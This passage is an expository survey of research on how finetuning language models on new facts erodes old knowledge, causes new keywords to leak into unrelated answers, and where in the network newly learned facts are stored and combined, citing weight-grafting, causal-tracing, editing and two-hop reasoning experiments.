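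The common shift also develops much faster than knowledge of individual people. What the new facts have in common affects every hidden state with weight α, whereas each new fact's own error affects its hidden state with weight only 1/n. In the simple network, α was 0.5 and n, the number of new facts, was 128, so the common part was 64 times stronger. The network therefore learns which half the answers are in well before it learns which answer belongs to each person, and the old facts collapse in the meantime.

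### Why normalisation reverses the shift

Because normalisation fixes the length of the hidden state, a larger common part shrinks the part specific to each fact. If the specific part has length 1 and the common part is perpendicular to it with length s, rescaling the total to length 1 reduces the specific part's length to 1/√(1 + s²). That is 0.71 when s is 1 and 0.45 when s is 2.

At first, the model is confidently wrong about the new people, so shrinking the specific parts helps with the new facts, and training increases the shift that shrinks them. Once the model has learned enough about each person, the specific parts point to the right answers and shrinking them hurts, so training reduces the shift. The same shift affects the old facts, so reducing it restores their specific parts too.

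In the simple network, the speed at which the shift grows has the same sign as

σγ_common − sγ_specific.

Here σ is the length of the specific parts, and γ_common measures how much the common direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions. γ_specific measures the same for the specific parts. Early in finetuning, γ_common is positive and γ_specific is negative, so both terms make the shift grow. Once the predictions have moved to the right half, γ_common is close to zero, and the shift begins to shrink when γ_specific becomes positive.

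The whole sequence requires three things: enough overlap between the keys, new answers from only one half, and normalisation. When the keys overlapped little, or the new answers came from both halves, the simple network forgot group A only gradually. Without normalisation, group A collapsed and never recovered, because the formula loses its second term, which pulls the shift back.

The transformer's timing fits this explanation. Changing the learning rate and batch size moved the lowest point in group A's recall from step 34 to step 100, but the model always recalled between 36% and 44% of the new facts at that point. This threshold isn't universal, since with 125 new people instead of 500, group A's recall didn't start to recover until the model recalled 89% of the new facts.

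Recovery is incomplete for two reasons. The force that reverses the shift comes from errors on the new facts, so it weakens as the model learns them. W₂ also keeps some of its bias towards the new answers. Freezing W₂ during finetuning let the simple network's recall of group A recover to 61% instead of 56%.

The later erosion comes from the small differences between overlaps that the approximation ignores. These differences shift each old hidden state differently, and no term in the equations reverses the shift. When the simple network got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer of a random new fact.

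### Testing the explanation by removing the shift

In the transformer, Palit and colleagues measured how finetuning had changed the answer scores for each old fact, then averaged these changes over all group A facts about the same attribute. Subtracting the average removed the collapse and left only the slow erosion. Keeping only the average produced a shallower collapse and recovery. The shared change brings the correct answers close to being outscored, and changes specific to each fact then lower many of them below another answer.

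That transformer had no feedforward layers. In a version that had them, recall of group A fell to 53%, recovered to 93%, then declined to 75%. At the lowest point, subtracting the average change raised recall from 53% to 99%.

Preventing the shift during training doesn't stop the erosion. Removing the shared part of every update to W₁ in the simple network prevented the collapse, but recall of group A after 5,000 steps was 45%, compared with 51% in ordinary training. Mixing 16 of the 128 group A facts into the new data raised the lowest recall of the others from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%.

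The researchers then finetuned OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with one billion parameters, and tracked 422 old facts from CounterFact. In one run, the new facts assigned random employers, birth cities, nationalities and languages to invented people. In another, they named the manufacturers of real products that the model didn't know. No new answer began with the same token as the answer to any tracked fact.

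Real prompts vary too much to average their hidden states, so the researchers changed the weights instead. For each of the 112 matrices in the model's layers, they calculated the total change since the start of finetuning and subtracted its largest rank-one part (the top singular direction). This part accounted for about 15% of the squared size of a typical change. In the simple network at the lowest point, its input direction is almost exactly the shared key direction μ. The table shows recall in OLMo 2 1B, which recalled 87% of the old facts before finetuning.

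| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, direction removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Subtracting a random rank-one matrix of the same size had no effect on the old facts. Subtracting the top direction made the model worse on the new product facts, but it did more than undo some of the training, because it restored more old knowledge than stopping earlier would have preserved. When the edited model knew 34% of the product facts, it recalled 88% of the old facts. At the point in ordinary training where the model knew the same share of product facts, it recalled 73% of the old ones.

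Recall of old facts began to recover by itself in the run with invented people, but not in the run with products. An invented person's employer can't be inferred from their name, so once the shift has moved the predictions towards employers, it can't help the model choose between them. The model has to learn each person separately, and the shift interferes with that. A product's type does narrow down its maker, since cars come from carmakers, so the common direction stays useful and training never removes it. Recall of old facts kept declining even after the model had learned every product fact, although removing the top direction restored most of them.

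If this explanation is right, the regularities that help a model learn new facts quickly can also keep old facts hidden. The comparison doesn't prove the explanation, because the two sets of new facts differed in other ways and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

### Why some old facts are more vulnerable

The common shift affects old facts together, but lasting damage depends on which subjects resemble each other. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. Accuracy on other known facts first rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown facts. Without the unknown facts in training, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

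To find out whether the loss came from the number of new facts or from their subjects, the researchers invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned up to a million of these facts. Learning a million places with realistic names lowered accuracy on old facts by 39 points, while learning a million with random identifiers lowered it by about 4. If the model had simply run out of storage space, the losses would have been similar.

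Intermediate names produced intermediate losses. The researchers replaced one or two pieces of the realistic names with pieces of identifiers and measured how similar the original model's activations for them were to those for real cities. These are the results for 10,000 new facts:

| Invented names | Average cosine with real cities | Accuracy lost on old facts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
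| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with the same kind of key overlap as in the simple network. A training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the score of "Greece" for Milan by

(size of the push towards "Greece") × (key of Bergadena · key of Milan).

With many new facts, these pushes partly cancel, and the typical total grows with the square root of the sum of the squared overlaps. Ten thousand new facts with an overlap of 0.1 each give a total push of √(10,000 × 0.01), or 10 units, while an overlap of 0.01 gives 1. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy when the total push exceeds the lead of "Italy" over the next most likely answer, so facts with a small lead should be the most vulnerable. Consistent with this, facts that the model had recalled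 only under some prompts lost about 21 points, compared with 13 for those it had recalled reliably.

In this experiment, the old representations didn't all shift in the same way. Drift, measured as 1 minus the cosine between a subject's activation before and after finetuning, reached about 0.11 with realistic names, compared with 0.05 for random identifiers, and the similarities between the old subjects also changed. This doesn't necessarily contradict Palit and colleagues, because the new places had the same countries as answers that the old ones did, and the training data also included old facts. In their experiments, both conditions weakened the collapse but left the slower erosion.

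Kaplan and colleagues cut the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2 with self-distillation, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. Self-distillation penalises the model when its predictions on the training text depart from those of an earlier copy of itself, here saved after the model had learned the question format. Penalties on weight changes helped much less, probably because even a small weight change can do a lot of damage if it affects keys that many old facts share. Freezing the feedforward layers also protected old facts, but the model then learned only about 1% of the new ones.

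### Twenty facts, one after another

Models may also have to learn facts at different times. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained a new rank-16 LoRA update for each fact and merged it into the weights before training on the next. For some models, they repeated the same statement in two formats; for others, they used 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

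Right after training, models that had seen repeated statements of a fact could often state it but not use it. Asked whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen, a model might say that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C but fail to conclude that the container would melt. Counting such answers as correct raised the score by 26 to 28 percentage points for these models, compared with 3 to 4 points for models trained on varied examples.

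After training on all twenty facts, models trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen, while models trained on varied examples correctly answered 46%. For a second set of invented facts, the figures were 3% and 37%.

The researchers taught models one fact and then ten others, to test whether retention of the first fact depended on its own training data or on the data for the later facts. The table shows how many questions about the first fact the models still answered correctly.

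| Data for the original fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Retention depended almost entirely on the later training. One likely reason is that steps on the same sentence push the weights in similar directions. Twenty-four equal steps in one direction move the weights 24 times as far as one step, whereas 24 perpendicular steps move them only √24, or about 4.9, times as far. O'Neill and colleagues found that repeated statements changed the weights more overall. They didn't control for this, so varied examples may preserve old facts partly because they change the weights less.

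Some models still assigned a higher probability to a fact than they had before training, even though they could no longer answer questions about it. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact. The researchers compared the log-probability of a standard statement of that fact before training, just after the model learned it, and at the end of training. In the median case, 69% of the original gain remained. For example, if learning the fact had raised the log-probability from −50 to −10, it would have ended at about −22. More than two-thirds of the wrong answers in these cases included content from facts learned later, which suggests that newer facts were crowding out the old one.

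This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than the experiments by Palit and colleagues, who brought old answers back, because a statement can remain more probable than before even if the model can't use it to answer questions. Some of the remaining gain may also come from familiarity with the statements' style, which the later facts shared. Training on twenty facts with varied examples also lowered average accuracy on a small set of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting questions from 81% to 62%. But the models could still answer 77% of application and composition questions when the researchers put the relevant facts back into the prompt.

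O'Neill and colleagues also tested whether the LoRA updates were interfering with each other. They used O-LoRA, which penalises a new update if its read directions overlap with those of earlier updates. The penalty reduced the average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Accuracy on application and composition questions about earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, which isn't a clear improvement.

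The old and new updates had little overlap for the penalty to remove. Random sets of 16 directions in a 2,560-dimensional space, the width of Qwen3-4B, would have an overlap of 16/2,560, or about 0.006. The penalty also compares the new update with the old updates rather than with the activations for old facts. An old subject's activation can have a large component along a new read direction even when the two updates are perpendicular. The null-space methods for computed edits avoid this problem by using samples of old keys.

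*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap between behaviour and knowledge for grammar. The researchers trained transformers on text from an artificial grammar, then finetuned them on text generated without some of its rules. The models quickly stopped using the missing rules in the text they produced. But they could still interpret those rules in context and use them for prediction, and lost this ability only after much longer finetuning.

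### When a new fact leaks into other answers

Finetuning can also make a model use a new fact where it doesn't belong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) called this "priming" in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They built a dataset of 1,320 short texts, ranging from true facts to fantasy stories and scrambled words. Each text contained one of twelve keywords that named a colour, place, job or food. One text, for example, linked the colour vermilion with joy.

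In each experiment, the researchers inserted one text into 20 to 40 consecutive training batches of eight examples. They then gave the model unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of sand typically is". After learning about joy, one model also described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion. The priming score is the average, over such prompts, of

probability of the keyword after training / probability before training.

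A score of 100 could therefore mean a rise from 0.01% to 1%, which would rarely change the answer. But the models also produced the keywords more often after training, sometimes in place of answers to which they had assigned a high probability.

The best predictor of leakage was how surprising the keyword was in its original text. Keywords that the model gave a probability below about one in a thousand before training tended to leak into other answers, while more probable keywords leaked very little. This relationship held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. With one presentation every 20 batches, the relationship appeared after three presentations.

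A surprising word may cause more priming because the model has to change more to learn it. Raising a probability from 0.00001 to 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 100,000, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies them by only 9. In PaLM 2, texts the model memorised faster during the first few steps also caused more priming. Llama and Gemma didn't show this link, and Sun and colleagues say the mechanism is still unknown.

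To test whether surprise causes leakage, researchers rewrote 48 of the texts that leaked most, adding intermediate descriptions before the keyword. A text saying that ripe bananas are vermilion, for example, might first describe them as bright red-orange. This made the keyword less surprising and lowered the priming score, which measures leakage, by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama. The models still learned the original texts. Because the rewriting also changed the wording and length, the researchers compared it with ordinary paraphrasing and with adding consequences of the text. The intermediate descriptions reduced priming more than either alternative.

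Another remedy was to undo the largest 8% of the weight changes after training. In PaLM 2, this reduced priming by a median of 96% while leaving memorisation largely intact. Keeping only the largest 15% preserved both memorisation and priming. This resembles the removal of the top direction in OLMo 2 1B, where the dominant part of an update also caused much of the unwanted damage. But the largest individual weight changes need not lie along the top direction, and nobody has shown that the two remedies work for the same reason.

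The common shift could link leakage to forgetting. If it makes "vermilion" more likely for every question about colour, it also makes the old answers less likely. The effect should be strongest for questions with similar keys, and the keywords did leak much less into prompts on other themes. But overlap alone doesn't explain why surprise matters so much.

### How much of the old circuitry continues unchanged?

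Newgas suggested that finetuning could add a new feature while existing circuits kept working almost as before. This is partly true of the information those circuits use. In the collapse that Palit and colleagues studied, most old facts kept their order within their own half of the answers, and removing the common shift made them usable again. The collapse came mostly from changes to what the model writes about each fact, rather than to which tokens its attention heads read. The query and key weights, which determine what the heads read, contributed only 11% of the shift in the attention-only transformer and 3% in the version with feedforward layers.

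A circuit can remain almost unchanged and still stop producing the right answer. Its input may include a new common component, or a stronger push towards the new answers may outweigh its output. In the feature-reader model, by contrast, damage came mainly from features growing, fading or rotating. The claim does not hold indefinitely, because small changes specific to each fact accumulate and eventually distort the information itself.

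Finetuning on the Scrabble scores of many animals could produce a common shift. The new answers would be numbers, which aren't needed to recall that elephants are afraid of mice, and prompts about elephants would have overlapping keys. The shift might last because an animal's spelling helps predict its score, much as the kind of product helps predict its manufacturer. But questions about fears are worded differently from questions about scores, which should reduce the overlap.

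Teaching a model one animal's score need not do much harm. In the transformer with feedforward layers, recall of old facts stayed above 90% after training on 250 or fewer new people. But the single-fact experiments show that a small amount of data can still have a large effect. Repeating one surprising sentence about elephants would be riskier than teaching the same score through varied examples.

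## Which parts of the network hold a newly learned fact?

Full finetuning changes nearly every weight, so a list of changed weights doesn't show which changes the new fact depends on. Some changes teach the model the format of the training text, and others, like the common shift, affect many answers at once. To find the changes that link one subject to one answer, researchers have to run the model with only some of the changes applied.

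### Why patching can't settle the question

Suppose we finetune a model on the casts of new films, then copy one of its activations into the original model. If the original model can now name Brad Pitt's co-star, the activation contained the fact. But an activation adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, so we can't tell from this test which of them supplied the name.

For example, suppose the finetuned layers below layer 20 raise the reading for the right co-star from 0 to 2, and layer 20 raises it to 3. Copying the activation after layer 20 transfers all 3 units, although layer 20 added only 1. Copying only what layer 20 adds would transfer 1 unit, but layer 20 may have added it because an earlier finetuned layer changed its input.

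Patching in the other direction, from the original model into the finetuned one, erases information. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, describe two ways this can spoil the answer when the patch is at the last token of a prompt, even if the patched layer plays no part in storing the fact. A patch in an early layer may remove information the model uses to select what to retrieve from earlier tokens, and a patch in a late layer may remove information that attention has already retrieved.

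### Swapping weights instead of activations

Nief and colleagues therefore left the activations alone and swapped the weights that act on them. For each component c, such as one matrix in one layer, and each token t, they chose a setting γ of 0 or 1:

weights of c at token t = original weights if γ = 0, finetuned weights if γ = 1.

The original model processes the prompt one token at a time. Before each token, the procedure swaps in any finetuned weights chosen for that token. It then runs the token through all the layers, saves the vectors that attention will use at later tokens, and restores the original weights. A later token can therefore use what the finetuned weights computed earlier, even if it is processed entirely with the original weights.

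The method's success suggests that the original and finetuned weights still used largely compatible representations. If finetuning had rearranged the model's representations, the original weights might not have been able to use the finetuned weights' output.

The researchers invented 1,000 film facts, each with two actors, a title and details such as a city and a genre. They turned these into about 10,000 training texts, using five templates for articles and five for questions and short statements. The main dataset combined real actors with invented films. They finetuned four models with 1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters: Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 1.1 2B, GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B. A typical test prompt was "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with".

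An answer counted as correct if the first token of the right name was among the model's five most probable next tokens. This is a lenient standard. In one example, Gemma gave "John" a probability of 90% and the right answer, "Uta", less than 1%, but this counted as correct because "Uta" ranked fifth. The researchers chose this measure partly because models can split a name into tokens in several ways and because grafted models sometimes favour common words like "the". Other cutoffs gave the same overall pattern.

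### Two routes to the answer

Using finetuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt recovered nearly all of the finetuned model's accuracy. Using them everywhere except those two places left accuracy near zero, about the same as in the original model. This held for all four models.

The two places correspond to two routes. In the enrichment route, the finetuned weights add information about the co-star while the model processes the first actor's name, which the original weights can extract later. In the recall route, the original weights process the name, and the finetuned weights produce the co-star at the last token.

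One route was sometimes enough. Grafting only at the last token gave 53% top-5 accuracy in Gemma. The recall route was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, and the enrichment route seemed to be strongest in GPT-2 XL. With finetuned weights everywhere except the last token, GPT-2 XL also did fairly well, but the other models scored near zero. Nief and colleagues suspect that tokens in the middle of the sentence can extract the co-star from the enriched name and pass it on, but they didn't test this.

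The last token of "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" is also the preposition that introduces the co-star. To separate the effect of the token's position from that of the word itself, the researchers tried a question that ended in "A: An actor named". The last token still mattered, so the recall route doesn't depend on that preposition.

The results were similar for invented actors and for real films with reshuffled casts, where the new facts contradicted old ones. The researchers also finetuned Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, with five rewrites of each. The two places together again recovered nearly all of the accuracy, but each route alone was weaker than in the main experiment. The same happened when they cut the learning rate to a tenth and mixed in unrelated text. A single route may therefore work that well only after heavy training on repetitive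 text.

### The reversal curse

Nief and colleagues used a known failure of finetuning to find out which components learn the fact itself. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) finetuned GPT-3 on statements about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some facts were always stated with the name first and others with the description first, with 30 facts in each group and 30 paraphrases of each fact. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model answered new questions correctly.

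| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the training texts put the name first and the question gave the description, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Including other facts in both orders in the training texts didn't help. But models can easily reverse a statement that appears in the prompt, so the failure isn't a general inability to infer "B is A" from "A is B".

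One explanation treats a feedforward layer as a key-value memory. Training on the name-first sentence changes the layer so that the key for "Daphne Barrington" retrieves information about the film. A prompt that starts with the film produces a different key, for which training has stored nothing. ROME's edits work in only one direction for much the same reason.

Some training methods overcome the reversal curse by teaching the model to fill in hidden parts of a sentence. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested whether models trained this way store one fact that they can use in both directions. On reversed questions about invented celebrities, BERT-Large scored 86.4% and Gemma 3 4B scored 45.0%. Both scored zero if training never required them to predict the name that the reversed question asked for.

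Even in the successful models, the feedforward activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. Some distance is expected, because the two prompts call for different answers. But if the model had learned a general way to reverse facts, the change in activations from a fact to its reverse might be similar across facts. In Gemma, a linear classifier couldn't distinguish those changes from the changes between unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues concluded that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries, though they couldn't rule out a nonlinear link. If they are right, one fact can have two locations even at the same token and layer.

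The reversal curse may be avoidable. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that adding a form of regularisation to the training data lets even a one-layer transformer learn to reverse facts.

### Separating the fact from the task

Nief and colleagues trained two versions of each model. They trained the task model on each pair of actors in only one order, for example with Tom Cruise always before Josh Hartnett, and the relation model on both orders. When a prompt gives Hartnett's name and the model has to supply his co-star, the task model has already learned the sentence format but can't give the answer. Whatever the relation model adds must therefore concern the fact in the direction from Hartnett to Cruise.

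The researchers grafted components of the relation model into the task model at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, grafting the feedforward layers and the attention output matrices gave nearly all of the benefit. An output matrix converts the information the attention heads have gathered into what they add to the residual stream. Also grafting the other attention weights, which determine which tokens the heads attend to and what information they gather, made little difference. Leaving out the output matrices lowered top-5 accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. Most of the benefit came from the last quarter of the layers.

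Then they started from the original model, which had seen neither the facts nor the format. The recall route then also needed the task model's attention weights, both at the first actor's name and at the last token. So attention seems to learn how to handle this kind of question, while the output matrices and late feedforward layers learn who starred with whom. This evidence comes from Gemma and Llama, because the recall route was too weak in the other two models.

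In 2023 experiments by Geva and colleagues, blocking attention damaged recall more than blocking feedforward layers. This does not necessarily conflict with the grafting results, because blocking a component tests whether the model needs it, while grafting tests whether the change to its weights matters. Attention may be essential for moving information to the last token and still need little change to handle another fact of the same kind.

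### The dispute over localization and editing

Before grafting, the main evidence about where facts are stored came from causal tracing, the noise-and-restore test that Meng and colleagues used to identify middle feedforward layers at the subject's last token. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found a similar pattern in GPT-J. Individual facts could differ from the average, as with Madame de Montesson, where the decisive token was "Madame" rather than the last token of her name.

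Meng and colleagues used these results to decide where to edit, and the success of their edits seemed to confirm the location. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this reasoning on 652 facts in GPT-J. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits to a layer should work better for the facts that tracing locates there. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

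ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation within a layer for tracing to predict. But when the researchers also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. They suggested that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". An edit in one layer could then override what the model had built up in others.

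Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a more extreme case, although they studied truthfulness rather than individual facts. They picked out the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in a seven-billion-parameter model, whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. A standard way of steering the model worked much better at these heads than at random ones. But when they used training to find the best edit for each set, 16 random heads often worked just as well. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five could each match the effect of finetuning across all the layers.

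A successful edit therefore shows that changing one place can control the answer, but changing many other places might also do so. Grafting is less open to this objection because it uses only changes that ordinary finetuning made, not a change designed to work at a chosen place. Researchers can still miss a route through the network when they use grafting, because they can test only a small share of the possible combinations of weights and tokens.

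Restricting finetuning to certain layers shows which layers can learn a fact. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) taught 25 new facts to Llama 3.1 8B, applying LoRA to either all 32 layers or only eight neighbouring ones.

| Layers trained | Direct and rephrased questions | Other uses of the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Eight early layers | 32.4% | 20.4% |
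| Eight late layers | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| All layers | 89.6% | 82.0% |

Training the late layers also worked better than training the early ones for other uses of the fact in four other models. Training all the layers changes more weights, but the general pattern held when the researchers matched the number of trainable weights. One advantage of training only the late layers instead of all of them was that the model was about 24 percentage points less likely to apply the fact where it didn't belong.

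Teaching a model a new word for a known concept gave the opposite result. Training only the early layers was enough for 97.2% accuracy on direct and rephrased questions, and worked better than training only the late ones. So a new name for elephants might be easiest to learn in the early layers, and a new fact about elephants in the later ones.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that editing methods still mostly change early feedforward layers and cites the tracing results as the reason. This is consistent with the finetuning results if many layers can store a fact. An editing method calculates a change for a chosen matrix, while finetuning follows gradients, and the easiest layer to change may differ between the two.

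### More than one way through the layers

Hochman and colleagues found further evidence that a fact's location isn't unique, for facts learned in the original training. In the first stage of their search for the layers that a fact needs, they take a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and copy Merkel's activation at one layer into all later layers, which stops those layers from developing it further. The search ends at the earliest layer where the model still answers "German" after this copying. On average, this was about layer 5 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and layer 8 in Qwen3 8B.

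Next, they run the same prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". They pass Merkel's activation directly from one selected layer to the next, while the layers in between receive Gates's activations. If the model still answers "German", it doesn't need Merkel's information in the skipped layers. At each step, the search skips as many layers as it can.

In Qwen, 78.6% of the resulting sets skipped at least one layer, but in LLaMA only 33.1% did, so most sets in LLaMA were an unbroken run of early layers. The last activation in the set often wasn't sufficient either. When the researchers kept it but used Gates's activations in all earlier layers, the model gave the wrong answer for 44.5% of facts in LLaMA and 56.1% in Qwen. Later tokens apparently need information from the subject's activations at more than one layer.

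The second set of layers they found for most facts ended much deeper, at about layer 14 in LLaMA and 18 in Qwen. For about a third of the facts, they could join the beginning of one set to the end of the other and still get the right answer. But where the second set ends depends partly on the test. When they replaced Gates's activations with copies of Merkel's from the preceding selected layer, the second sets in LLaMA ended at about layer 18 instead of 14, but contained nearly the same number of layers.

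These experiments change activations only at the subject, so they don't test which weights at the last token help to recall the fact. Together with the grafting results, they suggest that models can have alternative ways to recall a fact, in different layers and at different tokens. For newly learned facts, these alternatives may develop gradually. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) reports that a memorised fact spreads into more layers as finetuning continues.

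### What "where" means

Part of the disagreement arises because each method looks for a different kind of location.

| Method | What researchers change | What a location is |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | An activation | A layer and token where information about the answer is present |
| Editing | A chosen weight matrix | Weights that can control the answer |
| Finetuning a few layers | Small updates in those layers | Layers that can learn the fact |
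| Dynamic weight grafting | The weights used at chosen tokens | Weights that changed to learn the fact, and the tokens where they matter |
| Searching for sets of layers | The subject's activations | Layers that the subject has to pass through |

The model uses the same weights at every token, so a fact that persists between prompts is stored in the finetuned weights, not at a token position. When grafting at the last token works, it shows that the model uses those weights there. The enrichment and recall routes may use some of the same matrices at different tokens.

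None of these methods finds a direction. A rank-one edit has a known read direction and a known write direction, but finetuning usually changes a matrix along many directions. Grafting the whole matrix transfers all of these changes together, so it can show that a late feedforward layer is important without showing what that layer reads to recognise Brad Pitt.

In the Scrabble example, enrichment is what Newgas described, where the finetuned weights add "high-scoring" to the elephant's activation. In the recall route, the elephant's activation stays the same and the new circuit uses what the original model already computed. Gemma's 53% with only the last token grafted suggests that the recall route is often possible.

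## Do the model's existing circuits make use of the new fact?

New circuits can build on what the original model computes, but the elephant argument also raises the question of whether old circuits use what finetuning has added. Newgas expected the fear circuit to be "too unchanged" to read "high-scoring". That does no harm in the fear circuit's case, but it would matter for an old circuit that ought to use the score, such as one that finds the larger of two numbers.

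Researchers usually test this with two-hop questions, which require the model to combine two facts. A model that learned "John Doe lives in Tokyo" during finetuning should be able to name the language people speak in John Doe's city. It learned the language of Tokyo in its original training, so a correct answer suggests that an old circuit used the new fact.

### How an unchanged circuit can use a new fact

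*Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that OLMo, a seven-billion-parameter model, can use a finetuned fact to answer questions about its implications. According to the paper, finetuning stores the fact in a few "informative" components. Upstream components convert the name in the prompt into the input for these components, and downstream components convert the recalled fact into its implication, for example "Tokyo" into "Japanese".

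To find the downstream components, the researchers gave each component the input it receives in the finetuned model but kept its original weights. If its output then made "Japanese" more probable, the component could use the new fact with its original weights. Late feedforward layers and attention heads at the last token scored highest.

Whether these components can use a fact depends on where finetuning puts it. Feng and colleagues froze some layers during finetuning and tested two kinds of question. The model needs the new fact in the first step of reasoning for one kind, as with John Doe's city, and in the second step for the other. For example, after learning who the mayor of Tokyo is, the model has to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensō-ji temple. The table gives the average rank of the right answer among the options, where 0 is the top rank.

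| Frozen layers | New fact needed first | New fact needed second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no finetuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model recalled the new facts perfectly unless every layer was frozen. But when only the last eight layers could change, it stored John Doe's city in layers too late for the circuit that looks up a city's language to use. By contrast, a fact about Tokyo's mayor is useful only after the model has identified the city, so storing it in late layers works well.

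The downstream circuit also has to exist already. Feng and colleagues assigned a random animal to each city and invented two relations, "dax" and "wug". If Tokyo's animal was the tiger, "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". Models that learned such facts before their implications, or together with them, could later draw the same kind of implication from new facts, while models that were trained on all the implications first did much worse. They concluded that a model learns to use a kind of fact when it is trained on consequences of facts it has already learned.

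### Recalling two facts without combining them

Chaining two facts is much harder when both are new. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about invented couples and birthplaces. A model might learn that Russ is married to Hay and, separately, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models recalled such facts and could usually work out where Russ's spouse was born if they wrote down the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though the training data included answers to the same kind of question about 450 other couples.

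The models did better when one of the facts was old. For example, after Llama 3 8B had learned the favourite programming languages of invented people, it could sometimes name the creator of a person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of facts like this, it recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, and answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. If it had combined the facts whenever it could recall both, it would have answered about 64% correctly.

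*Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* reports a similar gap for real biomedical and academic facts. Dai, Rao and colleagues finetuned six models on 1,000 facts at a time. One biomedical fact named a protein found in embryos, IGFBP3, and another named a drug that targets this protein, mecasermin. The test question asked which drug targets proteins found in embryos. Before finetuning, the models answered fewer than 5% of the single-fact biomedical questions correctly. These are the results afterwards:

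| Model | Single facts | Two-hop questions | Two-hop questions, best patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.7% | 11.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 50.4% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 99.4% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 99.3% | 12.6% | 40.4% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 98.6% | 18.2% | 45.8% |

The gap was even wider for academic facts, where the models answered only 5% to 8% of two-hop questions correctly. They did much better on questions about what two things have in common, such as which protein carries two given drugs. Qwen2.5-7B got 77% of these right. The answer to such a question is also the answer to each of the memorised questions, so the model doesn't have to use one fact to look up another.

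Dai and colleagues also trained separate copies of four models, each on only the facts needed for a single question. With LoRA, the copies memorised the facts after about ten passes through the data. About a third of them learned to chain the facts, typically five or six passes later. Some of these may have reached the right answer without chaining, because they had learned very few new answers to choose from.

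### Moving the fact to another layer

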